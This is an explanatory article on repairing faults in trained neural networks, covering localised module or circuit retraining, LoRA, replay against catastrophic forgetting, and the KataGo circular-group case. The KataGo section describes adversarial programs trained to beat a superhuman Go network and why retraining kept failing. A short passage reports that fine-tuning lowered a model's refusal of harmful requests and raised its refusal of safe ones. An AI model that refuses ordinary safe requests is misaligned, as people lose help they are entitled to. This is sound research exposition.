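# Retraining one faulty module or the whole network: how localised model repair works and what it costs

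## What does it mean to retrain one module instead of the whole network?

Localised model repair corrects a specific failure in a trained neural network by changing only the part, called a module, that is thought to cause it. The usual alternative is to retrain the whole network. Developers add examples of the right behaviour to the training data and train again, with every part of the network free to change. Researchers have tried both methods on image classifiers, language models and robot controllers. Retraining the whole network can damage abilities that already worked, and a local repair to the wrong module may have no effect.

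Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small language model with 873 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does. In its thinking mode, it writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it usually gets stuck repeating phrases like "Wait, let me reconsider" until it reaches the length limit. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500, a mathematics test, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (words and word fragments) per answer. The model finished its reasoning on only one or two problems. Accuracy was still 15.4%, because an unfinished answer could contain the right result.

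A developer could train the whole model on examples of finished reasoning, or look for the weights that matter most to the failure and train only those. Syed tried something close to each. To make the training examples, Syed had the model answer 7,498 practice problems with thinking mode off, kept 7,111 finished, correct answers, and rewrote them in the thinking format. A broad repair that changed 409 million weights, nearly half the model, brought accuracy to 41.0%. Training just 1,398 chosen weights brought it to 41.0% in one test run and 44.8% in another, while training 1,398 random weights left it at 16.3%. In a larger edit of 139,750 weights, however, random positions worked about as well as chosen ones.

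### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A network calculates its output in stages called layers, and each layer has its own weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. For every weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats:

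$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a network that has already finished its main training. Freezing a weight means skipping its update. Syed also used gradients to choose the 1,398 weights, selecting those with the largest sum of absolute gradients over a sample of the training data.

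Most language models are transformers, and their layers have a structure that makes them fairly easy to take apart. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out as a running sum. Each token has a list of numbers, or vector, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A standard layer adds to it twice:

$$h' = h_{\text{in}} + \text{Attn}(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

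The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head compares the vectors at different positions in the text to determine how much information to bring from each position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the block's neurons. Because every head and block only adds to the stream, a researcher can isolate one, switch it off, or train it while the others stay frozen.

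### Three meanings of "module"

In the simplest sense, a module is a part of the architecture, such as a layer, an attention head, an MLP block or the output head that produces the final scores. Anyone can list its weights before studying a failure. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one such module, a block of consecutive layers in an image classifier, and froze everything else.

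A circuit, by contrast, is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. The network's design doesn't specify circuits, so researchers have to find them by analysis, for example with activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another. Which components are included therefore depends partly on the method and the cut-off the researchers choose. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits behind wrong answers to mathematics problems, using single rows of the weight matrices in MLP blocks as their units. They looked for a small set of rows whose removal corrects wrong answers while leaving right answers right, whereas most circuit research looks for a small part of the network that can reproduce a behaviour alone. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with about eight billion weights, the circuit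 for a mixed collection of errors contained 1.40% of the eligible rows, and they then trained only those rows.

Engineers also use "module" for a separately built component of a larger system. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines compound AI systems as systems that handle a task with several interacting components. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, built one in which a language model splits a hard question into sub-questions and a weaker model answers them, so each module is a whole network. When they trained the system only on whether the final answer was right, accuracy rose, but the share of sub-questions that already contained the answer also rose, from 14% to 60%. The stronger model was now doing work meant for the weaker one. Training can therefore shift work between modules even when designers set the boundary themselves.

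### One problem, with or without a restriction

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the faulty network and $\Delta$ the change that a repair makes to them. With $L$ as the loss on the corrective data, whole-network retraining looks for

$$\min_{\Delta} \; L(\theta + \Delta)$$

Localised repair solves the same problem under a restriction:

$$\min_{\Delta} \; L(\theta + \Delta) \quad \text{subject to } \Delta_i = 0 \text{ for every weight } i \text{ outside } S$$

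The set $S$ holds the weights that may change. Lee and colleagues described their method in essentially this form, with $S$ as a set of layers. If $S$ contains every layer, the result is ordinary fine-tuning. In Syed's smaller edit, $S$ is 1,398 individual weights, and for Liu and colleagues it is the rows of a circuit. Software engineers sort repair methods similarly, as in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Model-level methods retrain on better data, layer-level methods target poorly trained layers or structures, and neuron-level methods adjust the weights of particular neurons.

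Retraining the whole network allows every change that retraining one module does, so it can always match or beat localised repair on the corrective data, provided the optimisation works well. Any advantage of localised repair must therefore come from something that the loss on that data doesn't measure.

One such thing is performance on new examples. Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit of freezing to scarce data: with few examples, full fine-tuning may needlessly alter layers that were already close to right, and with plentiful data a larger $S$ should do better. Another is everything else the network used to do. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, put this into the definition of repair itself. If $V$ measures the fault, a repaired network $f'$ has to satisfy

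$$V(f') \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Acc}(f') \ge \text{Acc}(f) - \epsilon$$

The fault must fall below a threshold $\tau$, and accuracy on ordinary inputs may drop by at most $\epsilon$. Shrinking $S$ or including enough examples of old tasks in the training data can help limit that drop.

### Where LoRA fits

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a popular and cheap form of fine-tuning that people easily mistake for localised repair. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

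$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

In an example from *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), $W$ has 64 rows and 128 columns, so 8,192 weights. At rank 16, $B$ is 64 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 128, which makes 3,072 numbers to train. Because $BA$ is the same size as $W$, all 8,192 weights can still change, but only in coordinated patterns. Syed's broad repair was a rank-16 LoRA, which is how it altered 409 million weights.

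LoRA thus limits the form of the change, but it limits the location only if the developer attaches it to selected modules. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) introduces a method that attaches one LoRA adapter to one module. Placement matters at least in hybrid language models, which combine attention with other ways of processing a sequence. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) reports that adapting attention alone in these models gave competitive or better accuracy with the least forgetting, and with five to ten times fewer trained parameters.

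### Why a small change can have wide effects

Retraining one module can change much of the network's behaviour, even with most of the weights frozen. Later layers receive what the module adds to the residual stream as part of their input, so a change in an early layer can affect everything after it.

Syed's edit changes 1,398 weights, 888 of which are in four matrix columns in the first three layers. Each column multiplies a number that hardly varies from one token to the next, so changing the column adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream at every position. To check this, Syed trained only those four columns, which hold 4,096 of the model's 873 million weights. He then took the unedited model and added three fixed vectors instead, one per layer. On 96 problems, the model with the added vectors scored 45.8% and the model with the trained columns scored 42.7%, compared with 11.5%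 for the unedited model. The trained columns were therefore acting as a nearly constant addition to the residual stream throughout the model's reasoning.

The other difficulty is that modules have more than one use. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Retraining such a neuron to fix one behaviour may disturb others, and the corrective data may not reveal this.

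### Measuring a repair

Four measurements are needed to compare repairs: success on the failing cases, success on unseen cases of the same failure, collateral damage, and cost.

Success on the failing cases is the most obvious measure of a repair and the easiest to overrate. Liu and colleagues found a circuit in the language model Qwen3-8B for a type of error they label "dynamic state tracking". Switching the circuit off raised accuracy from 1% to 91% on the problems they had used to find it, but from 17% to 25% on rephrased versions of those problems. Syed's repair generalised much better. Editing 139,750 weights raised accuracy from 13.6% to 56.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems absent from the training data.

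Collateral damage is harm to behaviour that the repair was not meant to change. An average score can hide it, so it helps to count both what a repair fixes and what it breaks. Coelho and Solowjow (2026) did this in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, using an AI agent to edit about 6,000 of a robot controller's 3.35 billion weights directly, without training. One edit, for a gripper that hovered above a bell instead of pressing it, fixed 29 of 300 new scenes and broke 1. Another, for a hammer that missed its block, fixed 41 of 200 and broke 13. Both edits had a net gain of 28 scenes, but the hammer edit broke far more.

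The net effect of a repair also depends on how many healthy cases there are to break. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a language model mishandles. Given "fortawesome", for instance, one model described a game about building forts instead of an icon library. A crude remedy is to delete the rules that assemble such tokens from smaller pieces of text. This leaves the weights unchanged, but fixes still have to be weighed against breakages, as with a weight edit. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens and broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Because there were almost five times as many normal tokens, it fixed roughly 8,100 tokens but broke 10,300, leaving the model worse than before.

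Retraining a module takes data and computing time. Syed's 1,398-weight edit reached around 40% with fifty examples and about two minutes on one graphics processor. The total should also include the search for the module. Liu and colleagues had to run two rounds of optimisation, one of which involved repeatedly sampling the model's answers, before they trained the circuit.

To compare repairs across tasks with different scores, researchers often use recovery, the share of the lost performance that a repair restores:

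$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}{s_{\text{fault-free}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}$$

Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, give the example of a classifier that scored 71% before it was damaged, 12% afterwards and 49% after a repair. Its recovery, the share of the lost score that the repair regained, is (49 − 12) / (71 − 12), or 0.63. A recovery of 1 means full restoration, a value above 1 means the repaired network beats the original, and a negative value means the repair lowered the score further. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, tested two image classifiers on pictures with the colour channels reversed. Reordering the matching weights in the first layer corrects this fault exactly. Fine-tuning all the weights on 500 labelled images gave a recovery of 0.18 in one classifier and −0.61 in the other.

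Recovery can mislead when the fault is slight, because the denominator is then close to zero. In a round of tests where some faults lowered scores by only one to five percentage points, Li and colleagues recorded a median recovery of −5.05 for full fine-tuning on one kind of fault, which may amount to a loss of several points. The formula also requires a fault-free score, which researchers have when they planted the fault themselves. No one has a copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B that never learned to loop, so the nearest substitute is the same model with thinking mode off, which scores 41.0% on MATH-500. Measured against that score, the 1,398-weight edit, which averages 42.9%, has a recovery of 1.07, though a model that reasoned properly in thinking mode might well score higher than 41.0%.

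## What happens when the whole network is retrained on a changed data mix?

To retrain a whole network, developers change the data mix, the proportions in which different kinds of examples appear in training. They typically proceed as follows:

1. Collect inputs on which the model fails and pair them with good outputs. If there are too few, write or generate more.
2. Choose what share of the mix these corrective examples will make up.
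3. Add replay, meaning examples of tasks the model can already do.
4. Train all the weights on the mix.
5. Test the new model on the failure, on unseen cases of it, and on old abilities. If something has got worse, adjust the shares and train again.

The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a data mix for further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open language model. The replay data in the mix includes some of the model's original post-training data and new examples that the unmodified model generated. Generating examples lets developers focus on the abilities they most want to keep, such as chat or following instructions.

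### How the shares enter the loss

Suppose the mix has several sources, and source $k$ has share $w_k$ and average loss $L_k$. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The gradient is a weighted sum too, so the shares determine what happens when sources conflict. Suppose that increasing one of the network's weights lowers the loss on corrective examples at a rate of 1 and raises the loss on old tasks at a rate of 4. With 10% replay, the combined gradient is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5, so gradient descent increases the weight. With 30% replay, the gradient is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = +0.5, so the weight decreases. At 20%, the two terms cancel.

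When the data mix has only two sources, new data and replayed old data, two papers write the loss differently. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) use $(1-p)L_{\text{new}} + pL_{\text{old}}$, where $p$ is the replay share. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) use $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$. The two losses are the same up to a scale factor when $p = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A replay share of 1% therefore corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.01, while the $\lambda$ of 10 that Marek and colleagues use in several experiments corresponds to a share of 91%.

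Replay has little effect at the very start of retraining, because the model already does about as well as it can on the old data and the gradient from that data is close to zero. The gradient grows as the weights move and the model begins to lose its old abilities, which may help explain why even a small share of old data can be useful.

Retraining the whole network doesn't require knowing which module caused the failure. Training computes a gradient for every weight, and any module that can help lower the loss will change. This is useful when a failure has several causes or an unknown one, but it also means that modules unconnected with the failure can change. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines this in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model adapted to answer science questions. The model learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on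 example answers, than with reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning disrupted existing circuits of attention heads more.

### Why retraining causes forgetting

Suppose a model can do arithmetic and the new mix contains none. If $L_j$ is its loss on arithmetic, a small training step changes that loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_j \cdot \nabla L_{\text{mix}}$$

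Arithmetic improves as a side effect when the two gradients point in similar directions, and gets worse when they point in opposing directions. Because $L_j$ is not part of the training loss, nothing corrects the decline, and it can build up over thousands of steps into what researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven tasks separately. They tested each of the 14 resulting models on nine benchmarks from other domains. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose by at least three percentage points, 30 fell by at least that much and 41 changed by less. Thirteen of the 14 models got worse on at least one benchmark. In the most extreme case, training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions reduced its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 1.1%.

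"Collapse", which Abro and Tahir say happened in all 13 models, is a strong word for most of these losses. Nineteen of the 30 losses were ten points or less, and only the one on GSM8K exceeded 40. Still, gains outnumbered losses, so an average over the nine benchmarks could easily hide a serious failure.

Harmless training data also affected safety. After training on Winogrande, a set of commonsense puzzles about pronouns, Qwen3.5-4B refused 81% of harmful requests in one test, down from 96%. After training on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, the same model refused slightly more harmful requests, but its refusals of safe requests rose from 2.8% to 15.6%.

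### Repairing the damage afterwards

Developers who discover forgetting late can undo some of it without repeating the training. Abro and Tahir's method, DG-Hard, needs only the weights from before and after. For each weight matrix, it takes the difference

$$\Delta = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

and uses singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. Abro and Tahir assume that the new task produces a few strong patterns, while random variation between batches of training data leaves many weak ones. DG-Hard discards the weak patterns and adds the strong ones to the original weights. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength.

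On average, DG-Hard restored 80.9% of the lost score on damaged benchmarks and kept 73.1% of the gain on improved ones. The models retained 97.3% of their accuracy on the task they had been fine-tuned for, so much of the harm came from parts of the weight change that the new task hardly needed. In the GSM8K case, DG-Hard restored 87.6% of the loss, bringing the score to about 82%. Averaging the old and new weights restored slightly more of the GSM8K loss (92.3%) but slightly less across all the damaged benchmarks (76.3%), and it kept only 55.8% of the gains.

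A separate approach leaves the fine-tuned weights as they are and adds a correction. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, tested it on versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that they had adapted to 12 datasets with LoRA, so forgetting was not confined to full fine-tuning. They attach a small side network, with about 0.13% as many parameters as the main model. It reads the model's internal vectors and adjusts the last one before the output head:

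$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h + g(x) \, h_{\text{side}}$$

The gate $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt $x$. Training pushes it towards 1 on general prompts, where the correction should apply, and towards 0 on prompts from the new domain. A second network generates the side network's weights, which avoids training a new side network for every model. The second network's input is a record of how fine-tuning changed the model's internal vectors on 150 general prompts.

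Tang, Wang and colleagues trained the generator on nine of the domains and tested it on the other three. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks, and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score in their own domains. The 93.4% is a share of the whole original score, while DG-Hard's 80.9% is the share of the lost score that was recovered, so the two can't be compared directly. For example, if fine-tuning had reduced a general score from 60 to 50, a repaired score of 56 would be about 93% of the original but would recover only 60% of the loss.

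### How much replay is enough?

Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting in 1,500 fine-tuning runs, using language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and replay shares from 0% to 5%. They found that 1% was enough to prevent most forgetting, with little effect on the new task. They measured forgetting as a rise in the loss on pretraining text, and fitted this formula to the results:

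$$L_{\text{old}} = L_{\text{old}}^0 + A \, \frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1 + Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}^0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters and $p$ is the replay share. The other symbols are constants that vary by domain. Forgetting increases with more new data and decreases with a larger model, and replay has the same effect as making the model $1 + Bp$ times larger. With the constants for a set of mathematics problems very unlike the pretraining text, 1% replay divides the middle term by about 28, compared with about 2 for English Wikipedia.

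Larger training runs seem to need more. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, continued the pretraining of language models on German or legal text with fixed replay shares of up to 32%. At 10%, Qwen3.5-9B still had a rise of 0.075 in its general loss after training on legal text. Their results for 32% show both the benefit and its limits:

| Model | Loss on new text, without → with replay | Rise in general loss, without → with replay | Fall in task scores (points), without → with replay |
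|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.793 → 1.807 | 0.419 → 0.019 | 10.8 → 3.9 |
| Nemotron-30B | 1.812 → 1.818 | 0.437 → 0.130 | 5.0 → 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1.777 → 1.753 | 0.483 → 0.027 | 9.1 → 4.4 |

In the two Qwen models, replay removed about 95% of the rise in general loss but only 52% to 64% of the fall in task scores. Studies that measure only loss, such as Bethune and colleagues', may therefore make replay look more protective than it is. Qwen's original training data is not public, so Thede and colleagues substituted Nemotron's, which may account for some of the difference.

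A fixed share also protects abilities unevenly. Thede and colleagues found that the kinds of knowledge a model forgot most without replay were still the ones it forgot most with it. Their alternative scores every candidate example by how much its current loss exceeds a reference:

$$\rho(x) = \ell_{\text{current}}(x) - \ell_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

For new examples, the reference is a model trained only on the new data, so the score estimates how much is left to learn. For old examples, the reference is the original model, so the score measures how much the current model has forgotten. Each batch takes the highest-scoring examples of either kind. The share of replayed old examples starts at zero and rises as the model forgets, reaching 19% to 32% by the end. On legal text, Qwen3.5-9B's general loss rose by 0.031, compared with 0.075 when replay was fixed at 10%, and the model learned the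 new text equally well. The method was less successful at preserving task scores. After training on German, the same model lost 6.1 points, compared with 3.9 when replay was fixed at 32%.

The choice of replay data also matters. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They generated replay data by giving the original model only its start-of-text marker and letting it write. Penalising changes to the model's predicted probabilities on this text prevented almost all the forgetting. The same penalty worked equally well on another model's pretraining data. But when they trained on that pretraining data in the ordinary way, to predict the next token, the model forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second new kind of text.

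Replay also can't help much if the network has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues brought a model with six million parameters to that point by training it on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish. Further training on Spanish then made its English worse, however strong the penalty was. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English.

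Replay also adds computing time. To train on the same amount of new data with a replay share of $p$, a model needs $1/(1-p)$ times as many training steps, or 1.47 times as many at 32%. Replay can have benefits beyond protecting old abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replaying general web text also improved performance on the new task when examples of it were scarce. In their small models, the improvement matched that from having up to 1.87 times as much task data. The best replay share was lower for code than for mathematics or instruction following. In models with eight billion parameters, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and 2% on questions in Basque.

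Replay can also help in reinforcement learning, where the replayed examples are the model's own earlier successes. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that this helps preserve the range of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. In ten of its comparisons with ordinary training, replay did better in seven, worse in two and the same in one.

### Choosing examples from diagnosed weaknesses

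Developers can also be more selective about the corrective examples. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested in stages whether models understand chart legends, the keys that explain what each colour or symbol means. Qwen3-8B answered 75.5% of questions correctly when it only had to read the legend, 52.9% when it had to match an entry to the right part of the chart, and 43.6% when it had to extract a value.

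Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on two sets of examples with the same training budget. One was a random sample, and the other concentrated on matching and value extraction:

| Score (%) | Before | Random examples | Examples from weak areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All legend questions | 58.00 | 64.52 | 67.68 |
| Matching | 52.90 | 61.50 | 69.00 |
| Value extraction | 43.57 | 49.00 | 50.70 |
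| Reasoning | 47.09 | 55.10 | 52.10 |
| ChartQA (a separate chart test) | 83.80 | 82.65 | 84.32 |

The targeted examples did better overall, mostly because of their scores on matching. The random sample did better on reasoning, perhaps because it contained more reasoning examples. On ChartQA, random examples slightly reduced the score and targeted ones slightly raised it.

This kind of diagnosis identifies the examples the model needs but not which weights should change, so developers could use those examples to retrain either the whole network or a single module.

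### KataGo and circular groups

The Go program KataGo shows how much a change of data mix can achieve over several years. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and learns mainly by playing against itself. According to KataGo's training page, volunteers have uploaded more than 95 million training games since November 2020.

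KataGo plays far better than any human, but it misjudged groups of stones that form a ring. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an attacking program that exploited this by surrounding and capturing such groups. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developer described his diagnosis in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. He made small edits to board positions and watched the network's predictions of who would own each point at the end. The big errors appeared when an added connection closed a group into a ring. Like the LegendBench diagnosis, this identified the inputs that cause the failure but didn't trace it to a module.

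In December 2022 KataGo's developer changed the mix so that 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written positions with circular groups. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. The rest of the mix was almost all normal self-play, which served as replay and helped preserve the network's ordinary strength. The network improved gradually, first on positions shortly before a capture, and the developer expected the learning to spread back to earlier positions over successive versions.

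The repair eventually stopped the original attacker from winning any games, but attackers that trained further against the repaired network could still beat it. One won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues trained another that won 65% against a December 2023 version. After the developer added positions from their attacks to the mix, they trained a third, which won 56% against the May 2024 version even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. All three exploited circular groups. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit.

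A much larger share of corrective games didn't solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training in which 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest attacker, and trained a new attacker after each round. The final network beat all the earlier attackers, losing only a few percent of games. Yet a newly trained attacker beat it in 81% of games at 512 search steps per move. Training that attacker took less than 5% as much computing power as the defence. The network was harder to beat when it used more search steps.

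The main difficulty seems to be covering enough cases in the training data. Circular groups seldom occur in self-play, and they can differ in size, in what they enclose and in how the surrounding stones are arranged. People who understand one case can usually handle the others, but KataGo's network learned the variants in its training data without generalising well to new ones. Training on more examples of known failures may therefore leave many related failures in place, and testing on those same examples will not reveal them.

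The network's design may also contribute. KataGo uses convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of the board and pass information across it step by step. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer instead, but circular attacks beat that too. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a network that alternates the two kinds of layer. The original attacker's chance of success was 23.91% against this network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional one trained on the same human games. However, this was a test on 24 existing games. KataGo's retrained network had also done well against the original attacker, and failed only when researchers trained new attackers against it.

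## When should retraining one module be enough?

Unlike KataGo's developer, anyone who retrains a single module has to choose it first. The repair should be enough if four conditions hold:

1. The other modules already suit the target task, meaning what the network should do after the repair.
2. The information needed for the right answers still reaches the module.
3. The module can express the correction, so some setting of its weights would produce the outputs that the other modules need.
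4. The repair data determine what the module should compute. If several settings fit the data equally well, training may arrive at a wrong one.

Training also has to find the right parameters for the module, which isn't guaranteed even with proof that a correct output from the module would fix the failure.

### A worked example

Suppose module A receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and should pass them on unchanged as $h_1$ and $h_2$. Two later modules, B and C, each calculate an answer from them:

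$$\text{B: } y = h_1 + 2h_2, \qquad \text{C: } z = 3h_1 - h_2$$

A fault in A flips the sign of $x_2$, so that $h_2 = -x_2$. When both inputs are 1, the right answers are $y = 3$ and $z = 2$, but the faulty network gives $y = 1 - 2 = -1$ and $z = 3 + 1 = 4$.

Developers who notice only the error in $y$ might retrain B. B can learn $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, which cancels the flipped sign and makes $y$ correct for every input. But C still receives the wrong $h_2$, so $z$ stays at 4.

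Retraining A on examples of $y$ changes the module that is actually at fault, but the result is worse. The examples only require that $h_1 + 2h_2 = x_1 + 2x_2$, and infinitely many versions of A satisfy this. With B frozen and squared error as the loss, gradient descent ends at the version closest to the starting weights. In the faulty network, the coefficient of $x_2$ in $y$ is −2, and it needs to rise by 4. Adding $a$ to the weight of $x_2$ in $h_1$, and $b$ to its weight in $h_2$, raises the coefficient by $a + 2b$. The smallest change that gives 4 is $a = 0.8$ and $b = 1.6$, so the retrained module computes

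$$h_1 = x_1 + 0.8x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.6x_2$$

Now $y = x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 1.2x_2$, which is right for every input. But $z = 3x_1 + 2.4x_2 - 0.6x_2$, which is 4.8 when both inputs are 1. The error in $z$ has grown from 2 to 2.8.

More examples of $y$ wouldn't help, because this version of A already fits all of them. Adding examples of $z$ would help, because they impose a second requirement, $3h_1 - h_2 = 3x_1 - x_2$. Only $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$ satisfy both requirements, so training A on the two tasks together restores it exactly. Retraining B and C, each on its own task, would also correct both answers. But a third module that read the same two numbers would still give wrong answers unless the developers had noticed its errors and retrained it too.

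If A had deleted $x_2$ instead of flipping it, no change to B could help, because B would receive the same numbers for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 5), although the right values of $y$ are 3 and 11. Retraining A could work, because A still receives $x_2$. But it would fail if developers could train only a single weight that multiplies A's whole output, because no value of that weight would reverse $h_2$ and leave $h_1$ unchanged.

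### Why the right layer depends on the change

Lee and colleagues called their block-by-block method "surgical fine-tuning", and worked out when it should succeed in a network with two layers:

$$f(x) = v \cdot \phi(Wx)$$

Here $W$ is the first layer and $v$ is the last. Between them, $\phi$ replaces every negative number with zero. The network starts with no errors on its original data, and then the data change.

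Suppose each input is now multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$. Changing the first layer from $W$ to $WM^{-1}$ undoes this exactly, but changing the last layer may not be enough. In the simplest case, $W$ and $v$ are both 1, the original inputs are all positive and $M$ is −1. Every input is now negative and $\phi$ turns them all into zero, so no value of $v$ can restore the original outputs.

Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every right answer is multiplied by a number $t$. Retraining the last layer can fix this by changing $v$ to $tv$, but retraining only the first layer may not. For example, if $v$ is 1 and $t$ is −1, the right answers are negative, and the first layer can't produce them because $\phi$ is never negative.

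These two results explain why training the wrong layer fails, but not why training both layers could be worse than training the right one. For that, Lee and colleagues consider a network without $\phi$ and very few new examples. A small case shows what can go wrong. Let the network be

$$f(x) = v(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$$

with $v = 1$, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. In the original data $x_2$ was always zero. In the new data it varies, and the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$. The only repair example is the input (0, 1), with the answer 1. Training the first layer alone raises $w_2$ to 1, which makes the network right for every input. Training everything changes $v$ and $w_2$ together until their product is 1, and with very small steps they end at about 1.27 and 0.79. The repair example is now correct, but the input (1, 0), which the old network got right, gives 1.27 instead of 1. The weight $w_1$ never changed,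 because $x_1$ was zero in the only example, so it no longer matches the new $v$.

Lee and colleagues proved that in some cases first-layer training almost certainly reaches zero loss, while full fine-tuning has a higher loss throughout. The theorem doesn't indicate how common such cases are. In the small example, replaying the old input (1, 0) would also solve the problem.

### Tests on seven datasets

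Lee and colleagues then tested image classifiers on three kinds of distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it now handles. An input-level shift changes the images, for example by blurring them. A feature-level shift keeps the classes but changes what they contain, such as which vegetables appear under "vegetable". An output-level shift changes how the network's internal features relate to the labels. Training the first block worked best for input-level shifts, a middle block for feature-level shifts and the last layer for output-level shifts.

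The table gives accuracy on the new data. To find the best single block, the researchers trained each block separately and chose one using held-out examples.

| Dataset | Kind of shift | Before | All weights | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Input | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C | Input | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | Feature | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | Feature | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
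| CIFAR-Flip | Output | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | Output | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | Output | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

Retraining one block beat retraining the whole network every time, although the differences on Living-17 and Waterbirds are about one standard error or less. The largest gain was on CIFAR-Flip, an artificial test in which the researchers reversed the numbering of the ten classes. The images are unchanged, so the layers before the last one already suit the task.

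The advantage also depended on the number of training images and the training algorithm. On CIFAR-C, tuning the first block helped even with one image per class, but its lead over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of images grew. The gaps were also smaller with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent.

Two datasets with natural shifts gave similar results. On medical images from new hospitals, where lighting differs, training only the embedding layer at the start of a transformer raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.6%, while full fine-tuning reached 92.3%. On satellite images from other years and regions, training only the last three attention blocks worked best, reaching 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning and 36.9% for training only the last layer.

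Local training made a bigger difference when the new images had no labels. In this test, the network adjusted itself after every image to make its predictions more confident and more consistent across altered copies of that image. Confident, consistent predictions can still be wrong. On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% when all the weights could change and the changes accumulated from image to image, but rose to 49.0% when only the first block could change.

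To test the theory more directly, Lee and colleagues added random noise to one part of a classifier at a time and then retrained each part:

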